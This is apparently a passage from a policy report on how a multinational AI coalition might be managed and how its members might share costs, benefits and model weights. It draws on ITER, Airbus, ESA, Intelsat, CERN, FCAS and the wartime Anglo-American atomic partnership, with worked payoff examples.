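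In 2013 an outside team led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, reviewed ITER's management. In a summary that leaked, the team warned that the project "could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The team called the leadership weak and criticised ITER's staff for not treating the domestic agencies' success as necessary to their own. Claessens (2020), in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*, quotes the team's finding that long academic debates had delayed progress and that "key decisions lacked ownership".

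The director-general, Osamu Motojima, did not disagree. In a presentation that December, Motojima (2013) asked ITER's council for more authority and described centralising construction management as the key. He also told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people without regard to nationality. The council's American chairman replied that Motojima had always had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Both accounts could be true, since a formal right to appoint people is of little use to a manager who needs the governments applying that pressure to support the next budget.

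The council had also been slow to use its own power. A review by an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. The domestic agencies had troubles too. Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013) describes a consultants' report that found "cumbersome" decision-making at the European agency. More power at the centre would not by itself have made that agency, which is based in Barcelona, place its contracts faster.

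Uncertainty at the centre also meant that a member could manage its own part well and still not know what it would cost. US estimates of the country's contribution ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that officials could not use their estimates as a firm baseline, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule.

#### After the reforms

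ITER's council received Madia's assessment in November 2013 and the following February approved reforms in response to all of its recommendations (ITER, 2014). In March 2015 the council appointed a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, and endorsed his action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The plan gave him final authority over technical decisions, a joint board with the heads of the domestic agencies, and a reserve fund to pay for design changes. Aubinière had wanted much the same powers for ELDO.

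The reforms helped construction move forward, but ITER kept falling behind schedule. In 2022 managers announced that the joints of some vessel sectors were misshapen, which made the sectors hard to weld together, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. The Covid-19 pandemic had caused further delays, and the French nuclear regulator had held up assembly. In July 2024 ITER presented a new schedule and estimated the extra cost at €5 billion.

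| Milestone | Plan of 2016 | Plan of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The later milestones, which are easier to compare, show a delay of three or four years. That is a long time on top of the earlier delays. The nine-year gap in the first row is misleading because the two plans begin with different machines.

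ITER is a first-of-its-kind nuclear machine and would probably have been late under any management. A manager with final authority would have been most useful when the members were dividing up the contracts, before the suppliers started work. Settling an argument about a component is much easier than correcting a steel part weighing hundreds of tonnes after it has arrived from another continent.

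### One company, two versions of the software

Airbus shows that common ownership doesn't guarantee common working methods. It grew out of a consortium of national manufacturers and became a single company in 2001, just after launching the A380 airliner. Its Hamburg factory built and wired sections of the fuselage, and its Toulouse factory joined them to the rest of the aircraft.

Each A380 contained roughly 500 km of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed it with an older version of the program CATIA, while those in Toulouse had moved to a newer one. The two versions did not exchange design data properly, so changes made in one place did not always show up in the other. When workers in Toulouse tried to connect the sections, many of the wires were too short, and they had to redo much of the work by hand.

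Airbus delivered the first A380 in October 2007, about a year and a half late, and the whole programme ran about two years behind. In October 2006 its parent company, EADS, expected the delays to cut €4.8 billion from its operating profit by 2010. Several senior managers lost their jobs.

A chief executive could have ordered both factories to use the same version of the design software years earlier. But the factories had kept many of their national habits, and Airbus's parent company, EADS, had one French and one German chief executive until 2007. A multinational AI project could likewise let its sites use incompatible training software or data formats. Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" usually have the company's commercial success in mind, but its record also includes the A380's problems.

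### What can be divided in advance

Genome centres could work separately because everyone knew the borders between their regions and could check each region on its own. Detector builders had to agree on dimensions and connections first, but could then spend years in their own workshops. Some of the work on a frontier model is just as easy to divide, but the training run, which is the most expensive single operation, is harder to divide.

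| Work on a model | Can partners divide it in advance? | What remains to be joined |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning text | Yes, by language or subject | One format, and a check for duplicates |
| Writing tests | Yes, by skill or risk | A common way to score them |
| Small experiments on methods | Yes, if somebody assigns them | Honest reports, including failures |
| Pre-training | They can divide the chips and data, but not the result | Every update to the shared weights |
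| Generating practice answers for later training | Mostly | Updates to the shared weights |
| Serving users | Yes, by country | Very little |

Pre-training does not give each country or subject its own section of a model's weights. Text in one language can change how the model answers in another, and bad data from one partner can affect everybody's results. Pre-training is therefore more like assembling a rocket, whose parts must work together, than like sequencing chromosomes, which laboratories can do separately. Low-communication training lets partners keep their chips far apart, but someone still has to decide which updates to accept.

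AI laboratories can rehearse their collaboration on a small model for a few thousand dollars, whereas ELDO's partners could discover some faults only by launching an expensive rocket. If two partners' data formats clash, they should find out within hours. They could also agree beforehand who may reject a member's data or code, then submit a deliberately faulty contribution to test whether that person can block it. But some problems appear only at large scale, when a mistake may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

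These precedents are also a biased sample. Advocates name their plans after successes such as CERN, Airbus and Intelsat, not after failures such as ELDO. The failures covered here are also famous, because they were spectacular or expensive. Joint projects that produced average results, or that never got past the first meeting, are missing. A fairer test would take every large joint research project that governments proposed in a given period, record who had technical authority at the start, and only then look at how each one ended. Even that test would not fully separate the effect of authority from that of money, because the country that pays the most usually leads.

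The Human Genome Project took 13 years, and the LHC took 14 from approval to first beam. Chatham House expects that AI computing could expand faster than machines like the LHC because chips and servers are modular, so a coalition may not have to wait as long for its equipment. But it would have less time to repair its institutions. ITER appointed a new director-general about 16 months after receiving a damning assessment. If spending on leading AI training runs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a leading run would roughly triple in that time.

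## How members divide the benefits

A coalition that finishes its model still has to divide the benefits. Some cost almost nothing to copy, while others cannot be copied at all. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a consumer disk, so twenty members could each have a copy without taking anything from the others. But a chip answering a question from Toronto cannot answer one from Osaka at the same time. Income, jobs and votes also have to be divided among the members.

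A country that has a model's weights but too few chips must ration its use or rent machines abroad, while a country without the weights depends on whoever runs the model. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to license the models, have one central body run them for all members, or publish them. That choice also determines how much leverage the project keeps over its members, because it can cut off a member's access to a service if the member stops paying but cannot take back weights the member already has.

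Earlier joint projects divided their benefits by four main rules, each of which worked for a time and annoyed somebody.

### Payment by income, with open results

CERN charges each member state according to its net national income, averaged over recent years. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the budget. Members get a vote and a part in the work but no private claim on the discoveries, because CERN's convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Contracts mostly go to the cheapest firm that meets the specification. If a firm from a country that has won too little work bids slightly more, CERN can offer it the contract at the lowest bidder's price, which spreads the work a little without raising the cost.

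The countries that host the machines still gain more than the others, because local firms win much of the work and staff spend their salaries nearby. In 1994 Germany and Britain delayed approval of the Large Hadron Collider over this imbalance, and the two hosts, France and Switzerland, agreed to pay extra.

Open results that are worth money cause a different problem, because outsiders can profit from them. In 1993 CERN put its software for the World Wide Web in the public domain, and American companies made most of the fortunes that followed. Juijn and colleagues complain that the gains from European work on the internet largely went elsewhere. CERN's members could accept this, since they had joined for the physics. A coalition that builds a model to escape dependence on American companies would find it harder to accept those companies downloading the model for free.

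### Contracts in proportion to payment

ESA applies fair return and measures the result for each member with a coefficient:

coefficient = share of contract value ÷ share of payments

A country that pays 10% of the European Space Agency (ESA) budget and wins 8% of the work has a return coefficient of 0.8. ESA gives less weight to contracts that involve little advanced technology, so it cannot satisfy a member with construction work alone. ESA's convention set a minimum coefficient of 0.8, and members later raised it above 0.9.

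Fair return helps to raise money because a small country's parliament will vote for a space programme more readily if it knows that most of its contribution will go to the country's own firms. But managers then have to choose suppliers partly by nationality, and a firm that expects work because of its nationality has less reason to cut its price. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed fair return for duplicated capabilities and recommended phasing it out.

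How much the fair-return rule adds to costs is uncertain. Heuninckx cites estimates of 33% to 100%, but these come from weapons programmes, and good figures for ESA are hard to find. The premium should be small where several countries have capable firms and large where only one does. Advanced AI chips are an extreme case because no member of a middle-power coalition has a firm that could replace Nvidia, so fair return could cover only the buildings, power, networks and software.

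ESA's director-general, Josef Aschbacher, has suggested reversing the rule, so that firms would compete first and each government would then pay in proportion to the contracts its firms had won. This would remove the reason to move work to weaker suppliers, though finance ministers might object to not knowing how much they owe until the contracts are awarded.

### Votes that follow use

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, tied members' power to their use of the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested capital and paid charges for the service. In exchange, they got satellite links, a return on their capital, and free access to inventions and technical data. Their firms received contracts in proportion to investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. This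 was a weaker version of fair return, because Intelsat gave up the even spread of work when it became expensive.

The founders estimated future use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 km, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% between them, taken proportionally from everyone, and the United States had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. (The figures do not quite fit, since losing 17% of 60.1% would leave 49.9%.)

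Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a majority plus another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so they could help the United States overcome a European veto. Forethought reports that in practice members made most decisions unanimously.

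Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and began to move management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself. The system had covered every continent since 1969, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade.

Intelsat's pricing rules contributed to its end as an intergovernmental organization. It could not charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competitors forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Rich members were in effect subsidizing poor ones. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

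An AI project could measure use in chip-hours, but members could inflate that figure more easily than telephone traffic. A government that wanted more votes could have its ministries send the model millions of pointless questions. To prevent this, the project would have to count only paid use or average each member's use over several years.

### Know-how for everyone, and a prize for the loser

The European Union covers about 45% of the cost of building ITER and the other six members about 9% each, but all seven may use the know-how the project generates. They must license it to one another free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, and on equal terms for commercial fusion. Firms keep more control over know-how they had before they joined.

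Experience making a part is worth more than the right to read its drawings, so members insisted on making things themselves, and six of the seven supplied superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. Some know-how exists only in the heads of people who have done the work, so the know-how rule did not end the competition for contracts, though its drafters might have hoped it would.

Only one country could host the reactor. France and Japan both wanted it, and the members were deadlocked for a year and a half. In June 2005 they settled on France and compensated Japan, which would pay a tenth of the construction cost but fill a fifth of the staff posts. The EU gave Japanese firms some of its own contracts, worth another tenth of the construction cost, and agreed to back a Japanese candidate for director-general. It also promised to pay half the cost of additional fusion facilities in Japan.

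The bargain got the project started, but partly by limiting who could lead it. Limiting the choice of leader would be a major sacrifice in AI, where Abecassis and colleagues, Juijn and colleagues and Leicht all expect success to depend heavily on a few researchers and managers. A second data centre would be a better way to compensate a member that loses out.

### Three members with 100 to spend

In an example for comparing the rules, three members, A, B and C, fund a project with a budget of 100. A has the strongest firms, and C has the most users.

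| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Use of the model | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Contracts won on merit | 70 | 20 | 10 |

ESA's coefficient would be 1.4 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.5 for C. To bring all three coefficients close to 1, managers move work worth 20 from A's firms, giving half to B's firms and half to C's. If the moved work costs a quarter more, the total bill rises by 5 to 105, and the members share the increase in the same proportions as before.

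Suppose A and B both wanted to host the project and struck a bargain like ITER's. A hosts it, gives B's firms work worth 10, and pays the extra 2.5 itself. In each cell below, the first number is what the member pays and the second is what its firms receive.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by income, contracts on merit | 50 / 70 | 30 / 20 | 20 / 10 | 100 |
| Fair return | 52.5 / 50 | 31.5 / 32.5 | 21 / 22.5 | 105 |
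| Payment by use, contracts on merit | 30 / 70 | 30 / 20 | 40 / 10 | 100 |
| Payment by income, with a prize for the losing site | 52.5 / 60 | 30 / 32.5 | 20 / 10 | 102.5 |
| Payment adjusted to contracts | 70 / 70 | 20 / 20 | 10 / 10 | 100 |

A does best when payments follow use, because it pays only 30 and keeps all its contracts. C then pays twice as much as under the income rule, although it would also get the most votes. If C mainly wants the model, Aschbacher's reversal suits it best, because it pays 10 and accounts for 40% of the use. B gains from the site bargain because it could have blocked the project. C could not make that threat, so it gets the know-how but gains nothing from the bargain.

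These figures make fair return look better for B and C than it is, because firms have to do work in return for the contracts. Suppose a country's real benefit from each contract, in profits, taxes and skills, is 20% of the price. Compared with merit, fair return then costs A 6.5 and brings B 1 and C 1.5, so the three together lose 4. If A kept the merit-based contracts and paid B and C the same gains in cash, it would be 4 better off than under fair return. If B's benefit were less than 12% of a contract's price, even B would lose from fair return.

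Governments rarely choose the cash transfer, because a minister can open a data centre and voters can work in it, while few voters notice a transfer in the budget. A better argument for moving the work is that C's firms may learn from their first contracts. If they do, the 25% premium may shrink, and in ten years the coalition may have two good suppliers instead of one. Fair return is therefore easiest to defend for work that C's firms could plausibly learn to do well.

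### The fighter that its makers could not share

France, Germany and Spain's recent argument over work and leadership in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) ended badly. France and Germany launched the project in 2017 to replace their current fighters by about 2040, and Spain joined later. Its estimated cost was €100 billion. It was to include a new fighter, drones to fly with it, and a network called the "combat cloud" to connect everything.

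In 2019 France's Dassault and the European company Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead on the FCAS fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries. An equal split of the fighter work among the countries would have given Airbus two-thirds and Dassault, the leader, only one-third. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, insisted on real control, while Airbus and German industry objected to losing influence over decisions.

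The French and German sides of the joint fighter project also disagreed about sharing knowledge. Interfax-Ukraine's *Провал франко-німецького проєкту винищувача не завадив оборонній співпраці сторін* (2026) reports that the French side flatly refused to share its secret know-how, while Airbus demanded equal access to the technology and an equal share of the work. Each position was reasonable given that side's interests. Dassault had built fighters alone for decades, and by sharing its know-how it would have been training a competitor. Germany did not want to pay for an aircraft that its own engineers might not be able to modify.

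Military requirements were an obstacle, along with money and pride. France needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany did not. On 8 June 2026 the German government announced that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Macron had given up on the joint fighter. Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* reports that, according to a German official who spoke to AFP, the two leaders had concluded that the companies would not reach an agreement. The aircraft's first demonstrator had been due to fly that year.

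The partners have since pursued separate plans. France is developing a national fighter to begin conventional missions in 2040, according to UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure*. Trappier, whose company would build it, thinks it could cost less than €50 billion to develop, which may still be more than France's share of a joint aircraft. Germany may join the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, or back a new European one led by Airbus. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz joint development in October, according to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026). The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027 but worries that Germany's entry could delay the others, who spent years agreeing on their own contracts.

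In November, Pistorius said that the founders of FCAS had paid too much attention to its "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts, but that governments were not to blame. These claims are hard to reconcile, since governments chose the partners, accepted different requirements and could have settled the contracts before starting.

Work on the combat cloud is supposed to continue. The partners could not agree to build an aircraft together, but they can still link aircraft they have built separately, which gives some support to the idea of linking AI laboratories through common interfaces. The most relevant part of the dispute, though, is about the know-how each partner already had. An AI project that absorbed Mistral and Cohere would need both companies' training methods from the first day, and each company would be teaching the other's engineers. Abecassis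 and colleagues want an agreement that protects existing know-how and shares what the partners develop together. But engineers build new methods out of existing ones, so the founders would probably have to buy the existing know-how outright, as they would under Leicht's plan to buy the companies.

### Five proposals for AI

The designs for a joint AI project are based on parts of all these rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested another arrangement, open global investment, in which governments and individuals around the world would buy shares in one or more private AI companies.

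| Proposal | What sets a government's share | What the share brings |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Investment within fixed quotas: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders together | Profits and votes in proportion, and the right to buy the best chips |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Money, computing, data or staff contributed | Licences and access on the same scale |
| Juijn and colleagues | A shareholding, on terms that favour smaller countries | Part of the income from licences and paid access |
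| Leicht | Public money invested | Shares that a government cannot cash in early, and use of the model |
| Bostrom | Shares bought on the market | Dividends and votes, but no guaranteed access |

MacAskill's quotas for Forethought come closest to Intelsat's, but votes depend on ownership rather than use. The remaining equity includes 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the project's rules on training, and 23% that later members can buy. Companies may buy some of that 23%, but they would get profits without votes. If companies bought all of it and nobody else could cast those votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. The only restraint would then be the requirement that two-thirds of the founders also agree, which is missing from the draft treaty. At Intelsat, the United States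 always needed some allied votes for the most important decisions.

Licences scaled to contribution, as in the Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, reward members for giving more, but somebody has to decide how many chips equal ten years of hospital records or a team of thirty engineers. CERN's detector collaborations agree on the value of each part before anyone builds it, and an AI project could do the same with a list of values that it revised every year. In the example, C would receive 20% of the licences but need 40% of the use. If the licence is for a copy of the weights, C can buy its own chips to run the model as much as it needs. If it is for time on the project's machines, C must buy the other 20% from A, the only member whose share exceeds its use.

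Juijn and colleagues do not explain how their shareholding would favour smaller countries while still encouraging large ones to invest. The project could divide half the profits by payment and half equally, which would give A 42%, B 32% and C 27% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A's share of the profits would then be smaller than its share of the investment, and it might want more votes in compensation. Juijn and colleagues also want the project to earn enough to repay any common EU borrowing, so creditors could receive most of the income for some years. The project would have less to sell if it published its best models, so the need for income would push it towards the closed approach of the American companies.

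Leicht wants treasuries to bear the early risk and own the resulting company. If it succeeds, they could later sell some of their shares. A government that left early would lose what it had put in, which would be $100 billion for a member with a fifth of a $500 billion project. That is a strong reason to stay as long as the shares look valuable, but a weak one if the project is failing. He also suggests that companies could pay for exclusive access or specially adapted models, which might upset members whose own firms could not afford them.

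Bostrom's plan avoids most of the bargaining, because stock markets already have rules for dividing profits. He would let foreign governments buy large stakes, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Voting power would be separate from the right to profits. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, and only founders or citizens of countries that accept a common safety framework could hold the shares with more votes. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. It would lose more by breaking this promise if the company had data centres in several countries.

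He argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else at 0.96. By the same method, a project owned equally by the people of the EU, Canada and Australia scores 0.94. The differences are small, and all these arrangements leave most people with nothing or next to nothing.

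For middle powers, the larger weakness is that investing does not guarantee access. Bostrom accepts that the host government could still block sales of the best systems abroad. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar had both invested in Anthropic before June 2026, but the American order shut out their citizens along with everyone else's. Dividends would partly compensate a country whose hospital system had lost its AI, but they would not get the hospital system running again.

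### Linked laboratories and the free rider

Linking national laboratories causes few arguments over contracts, because each government spends its own money at home. This is strict fair return, with a coefficient of 1 for every member, and it has the same drawback, in that B and C pay their own firms even when A's might do the work better. The harder questions are about what the laboratories make together.

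A single project can own its models, as MacAskill's treaty provides. Linked laboratories that train one model together may have no common body to own it. Copyright may not settle who owns the model, because courts in many countries have not yet decided whether it protects weights. National laws also differ on joint ownership. A co-owner of a patent can license it without the other owners' consent in the United States, but needs their consent in Britain and Japan. Partners who sign a memorandum of understanding can leave these matters open only until one of them receives an offer for the model.

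The partners could give the model's weights to a small foundation, with a contract that specifies who may change, sell or publish them and what a departing laboratory may keep. Or they could release everything under an open licence, which makes ownership almost irrelevant but gives outsiders the model for free. An open licence suits universities better than companies that hope to rely on sales for income.

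Under either arrangement, a laboratory may take the results and contribute little. Suppose one of four partner laboratories spends 10 on cleaning data, and the improvement is worth 4 to each partner. The group gains 16, but the laboratory that did the work gains only 4, so each laboratory would rather another did it.

The usual remedy is to tie benefits to contributions, which requires a way to measure contributions. Chip-hours are easy to count, but a laboratory can run its chips on useless work. Counting words of data encourages partners to submit large amounts of poor text. A better measure is how much each contribution improves the model, and economists have a method for dividing the credit, called the Shapley value. Suppose a model scores 50 on an agreed test when trained on partner A's data, 40 when trained on partner B's, and 70 when trained on both.

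| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

The method gives each partner its average contribution over all possible orders of joining, and the credits add up to the joint score. Comparing every combination would take 15 separate training runs for four partners and more than a million for twenty. In practice, the partners would test a sample of combinations on small models and hope that the results held for the large one. They would also have to agree on the test. Good data in Icelandic will hardly raise a score based mainly on English and programming, so the data's owners would get little credit for something the partnership may badly want.

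Once the partners know who has contributed, they need a penalty they can impose under a memorandum. A fine would require a court, so delayed access is more practical. Contributors could receive each new version at once and the others six months later, a significant loss because models become outdated quickly. The genome project could enforce its sharing rule because two funders paid for most of the work and could carry on without a centre that broke it. A group of equal governments has no such members, and diplomats may object to punishing a friendly country for poor data. The penalty is more likely to work if it is automatic and the partners agree on it before they know whom it will affect.

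### What outsiders would get

Countries outside the coalition might be affected by the model without having had any say in it. Giving them the model file would take the fewest resources, but members could not reverse it, and it would help rivals as much as poor countries. Giving them access to the model instead would use computing power every day. If Leicht's project set aside 5% of its 3 million chips for outsiders, they would get 150,000, more than the 100,000 planned for one of the EU's gigafactories. Members would notice that loss and should expect to argue about it whenever chips are scarce.

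MacAskill would give outsiders money as well. Countries in good standing would share the 10% he reserves for them, with half split equally and half divided by population. If 180 countries with a total of 8 billion people qualified and the project made $100 billion a year, a country of 10 million would receive about $34 million, or $3.40 a person. India would get around $930 million, or roughly 64 cents a person. These sums would be useful to a small government but would hardly compensate a country whose export industries had lost their customers to AI. The same shares would matter much more if AI brought in trillions, as he thinks possible.

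Other proposals would admit outsiders on certain conditions. Juijn and colleagues would readily admit non-European members to open research, but would limit the sensitive part to countries with strong computer security and perhaps a good record on the rule of law. Under Leicht's proposal, outsiders who pay would get guaranteed access but not a full vote. CERN has long done something similar. The United States never became a member, but it contributed more than $500 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors, and American physicists work there in large numbers. Poor countries cannot afford to pay for access, so a coalition that wants their support will have to give them something in return.

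Abecassis and colleagues hope that shared control will lead members to share more, since members with different interests will find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from everybody. This may be true of ordinary use, but if decisions must be unanimous, one member whose interests differ could block a gift that the rest support.

### Choosing a rule for each benefit

A government that mainly wants protection from being cut off should ask for a copy of the model weights and enough chips on its own soil to run them, since shares and licence income are poor substitutes. If the coalition mainly wants to reach the frontier, it should award contracts on merit and compensate members that lose out with money, research posts or part of the computing. Fair return makes more sense when the aim is to build up industry in every member country. Managers should then balance each country's contracts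 against its contributions over the whole programme and several years, so they can still choose the best supplier for each job. For a project that seeks a monopoly on safety grounds, sharing income and supervised use is more sensible than handing out weights.

A coalition can use different rules for different costs. Suppose training accounts for 60 of the 100 in the example and running the model accounts for 40. Members could divide the 60, which is a fixed cost, by income, and divide the 40 by how much each member uses the model.

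| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, by income | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Running, by use | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 42 | 30 | 28 |

C pays more than the 20 it would owe if costs were divided by income, but much less than the 40 it would owe if all costs were divided by use. It also has a reason not to waste computing. Each member could have a copy of the weights and all the know-how, since sharing these takes little from the others. The remaining complaint is that A's firms get 70% of the contracts. A can settle it most cheaply by paying B and C cash, if their governments are willing to justify accepting it to their voters.

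## Whether the agreements last

A rule for dividing benefits is useful to a member only while the others follow it. Past international agreements only partly support the expectation that a single project's treaty would last longer than the memorandum that usually links national laboratories, especially once the technology becomes valuable enough to tempt partners to leave.

### Why governments stay informal

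Governments sign treaties in public and stake their reputations on keeping them. Charles Lipson, a political scientist, argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that governments often choose informal agreements to avoid making such a public pledge. They can reach an informal agreement quickly and quietly, without asking a parliament to ratify it, and can change or drop it later. But the commitment is weaker because the promises are less visible and more ambiguous.

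Informal deals can still settle major matters. Lipson points out that one of them ended the Cuban missile crisis. The United States secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey, and did so within six months. But that was a single exchange, which each side could check, whereas partner laboratories would have to keep sharing for years.

Treaties also vary in how firmly they bind, depending on how precise their terms are and whether members let a court or another outside body settle disputes. A vague treaty is easier to sign when nobody knows what the technology will be worth, but it leaves more to argue about later.

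Informal cooperation works well when each country can carry out its part at home. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) gives the example of the Basel Committee, whose standards for supervising banks have no legal force. National authorities apply them through their own rules.

Informal bodies also end less often than one might expect. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) counted 149 bodies, such as the G20, that governments had created since 1815 and that began with neither a treaty nor a secretariat. Only 19 of them, or 13%, had ended without a replacement. By another scholar's count, 178 of 528 treaty organisations, or 34%, had ended. The difference is surprising because treaty organisations have staff who will fight to keep them going.

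The comparison makes informal bodies look more durable than they are. They are younger on average, so they have had less time to dissolve, and those that ended quickly are the hardest to find in the records. A body also counts as surviving if its ministers keep meeting long after they have stopped sharing anything useful. Finally, Vabulas and Snidal left out networks of technical officials who cannot make broad political commitments, and most linked laboratories would resemble those networks.

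Of the 149 bodies, 36 became more formal, but only 11 of those acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, which took more than 20 years on average. A coalition that started its AI laboratories under a memorandum, hoping to sign a treaty once its members trusted one another, would have to move much faster.

### When it pays to leave

Game theorists have a simple model of cooperation without a court to enforce it. Two laboratories decide in each round whether to share their results. If both share, each gains R. If one takes the other's results and withholds its own, it gains T and the other gets nothing. If both withhold, each gains P. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, withholding is the better choice in a single round, whatever the other laboratory does.

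Repetition can change that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each laboratory puts on the next round compared with this one. Suppose each shares until the other cheats, and then never shares again. A laboratory that always shares can expect R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). One that cheats now gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if

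δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose a country receives a payoff of 3 in each period while all partners cooperate, 5 in the period when it cheats, and 1 in every period after that. It has reason to keep cooperating only if it values the next period's payoff at least half as much as the current one. If the payoff from cheating rises to 9, that threshold rises to three-quarters.

| Situation | T | R | P | Threshold for δ |
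|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Every payoff doubles | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Cheating becomes more profitable | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sharing becomes more profitable too | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Each has a better fallback | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

A partnership is at risk when a laboratory would gain much more by keeping an advance secret than by sharing it, as with a new training method that might put one partner a year ahead. A more valuable technology does not by itself break up a partnership, because doubling every payoff leaves the threshold for leaving unchanged. Good open models can also weaken a partnership, because a laboratory that can use them instead loses less if it breaks up.

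Fast progress can also reduce δ. According to *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter that uses the same starting payoffs, cooperation unravels if both players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to share in that round, so nobody has a reason to share in the one before it, and so on back to the start. AI partners would not know when the last round is, but they might expect one of them to get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others. If they put the chance of that at 30% a year, δ for a one-year round can be at most 0.7, which is too low when the threshold is 0.75.

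Partners can compensate by checking on one another more often. With six-month rounds, the same expectations give a δ of √0.7, or about 0.84, and cooperation holds again. The genome centres' rule of releasing data within a day made frequent checks possible. But such checks do little if a partner can take the whole benefit at once, for instance by copying the weights and leaving.

The model has only two players, who always notice cheating and never forgive it, whereas ten governments might disagree about whether anyone had cheated. A treaty can give countries more to lose by leaving and make leaving harder to hide, but it cannot supply a police force to enforce its terms. As Lipson notes, a country can in practice always withdraw, whether or not the text allows it.

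### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain's wartime partnership with the United States is the nearest precedent for an informal agreement on a technology that suddenly became decisive. In 1941 British scientists were ahead on how to build an atomic bomb, and Britain hesitated when President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. By early 1943 the American programme was far larger, and its managers had stopped sharing most of their information with Britain.

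Winston Churchill restarted the exchange with the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed in August 1943. Dozens of British scientists then joined the American project, about two dozen of them at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The two leaders kept the agreement secret and did not ask Congress to approve it.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Neither country will use the bomb against others without the other's consent (1943) | Britain consented to its use against Japan, then gave up this right in 1948 |
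| People working on the same part of the project will exchange information fully (1943) | Congress ended most of the exchange in 1946 |
| Full military and commercial collaboration will continue after Japan's defeat (1944) | After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find their copy |
| The United States, Britain and Canada want "full and effective cooperation" (1945) | President Truman denied that this obliged him to help Britain build an atomic plant |

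In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor. It prohibited Americans from giving secret atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain. Senator McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement.

Britain lost access to American weapon designs and to data from the plants that made the explosive material. It kept what its scientists had learned and a claim on uranium that the allies had been buying together. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb alone. A year later Britain let the United States have more of the uranium in exchange for limited information. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only with the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, almost twelve years after the McMahon Act. By then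 Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite.

The agreement had the advantages Lipson describes, and they contributed to its failure. Roosevelt and Churchill could act quickly because they did not have to persuade Congress, but Congress then passed a law without knowing what the president had promised. A treaty would have made that less likely, but it might not have saved the partnership, because Congress can override a treaty in American law with a later statute. While Congress was considering the bill, the arrest of a British physicist for passing secrets to the Soviet Union also made sharing less popular.

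The incentives had changed as well. The war had given both countries a reason to cooperate, and once it ended there was little future cooperation to protect. The United States expected to gain a lot from a monopoly and little from further British help. By 1958 Britain had its own results to trade, and it was able to negotiate its way back partly because it had kept working alone. This favours keeping a capable national laboratory. But Britain had to wait twelve years, and in AI the excluded partner might never catch up.

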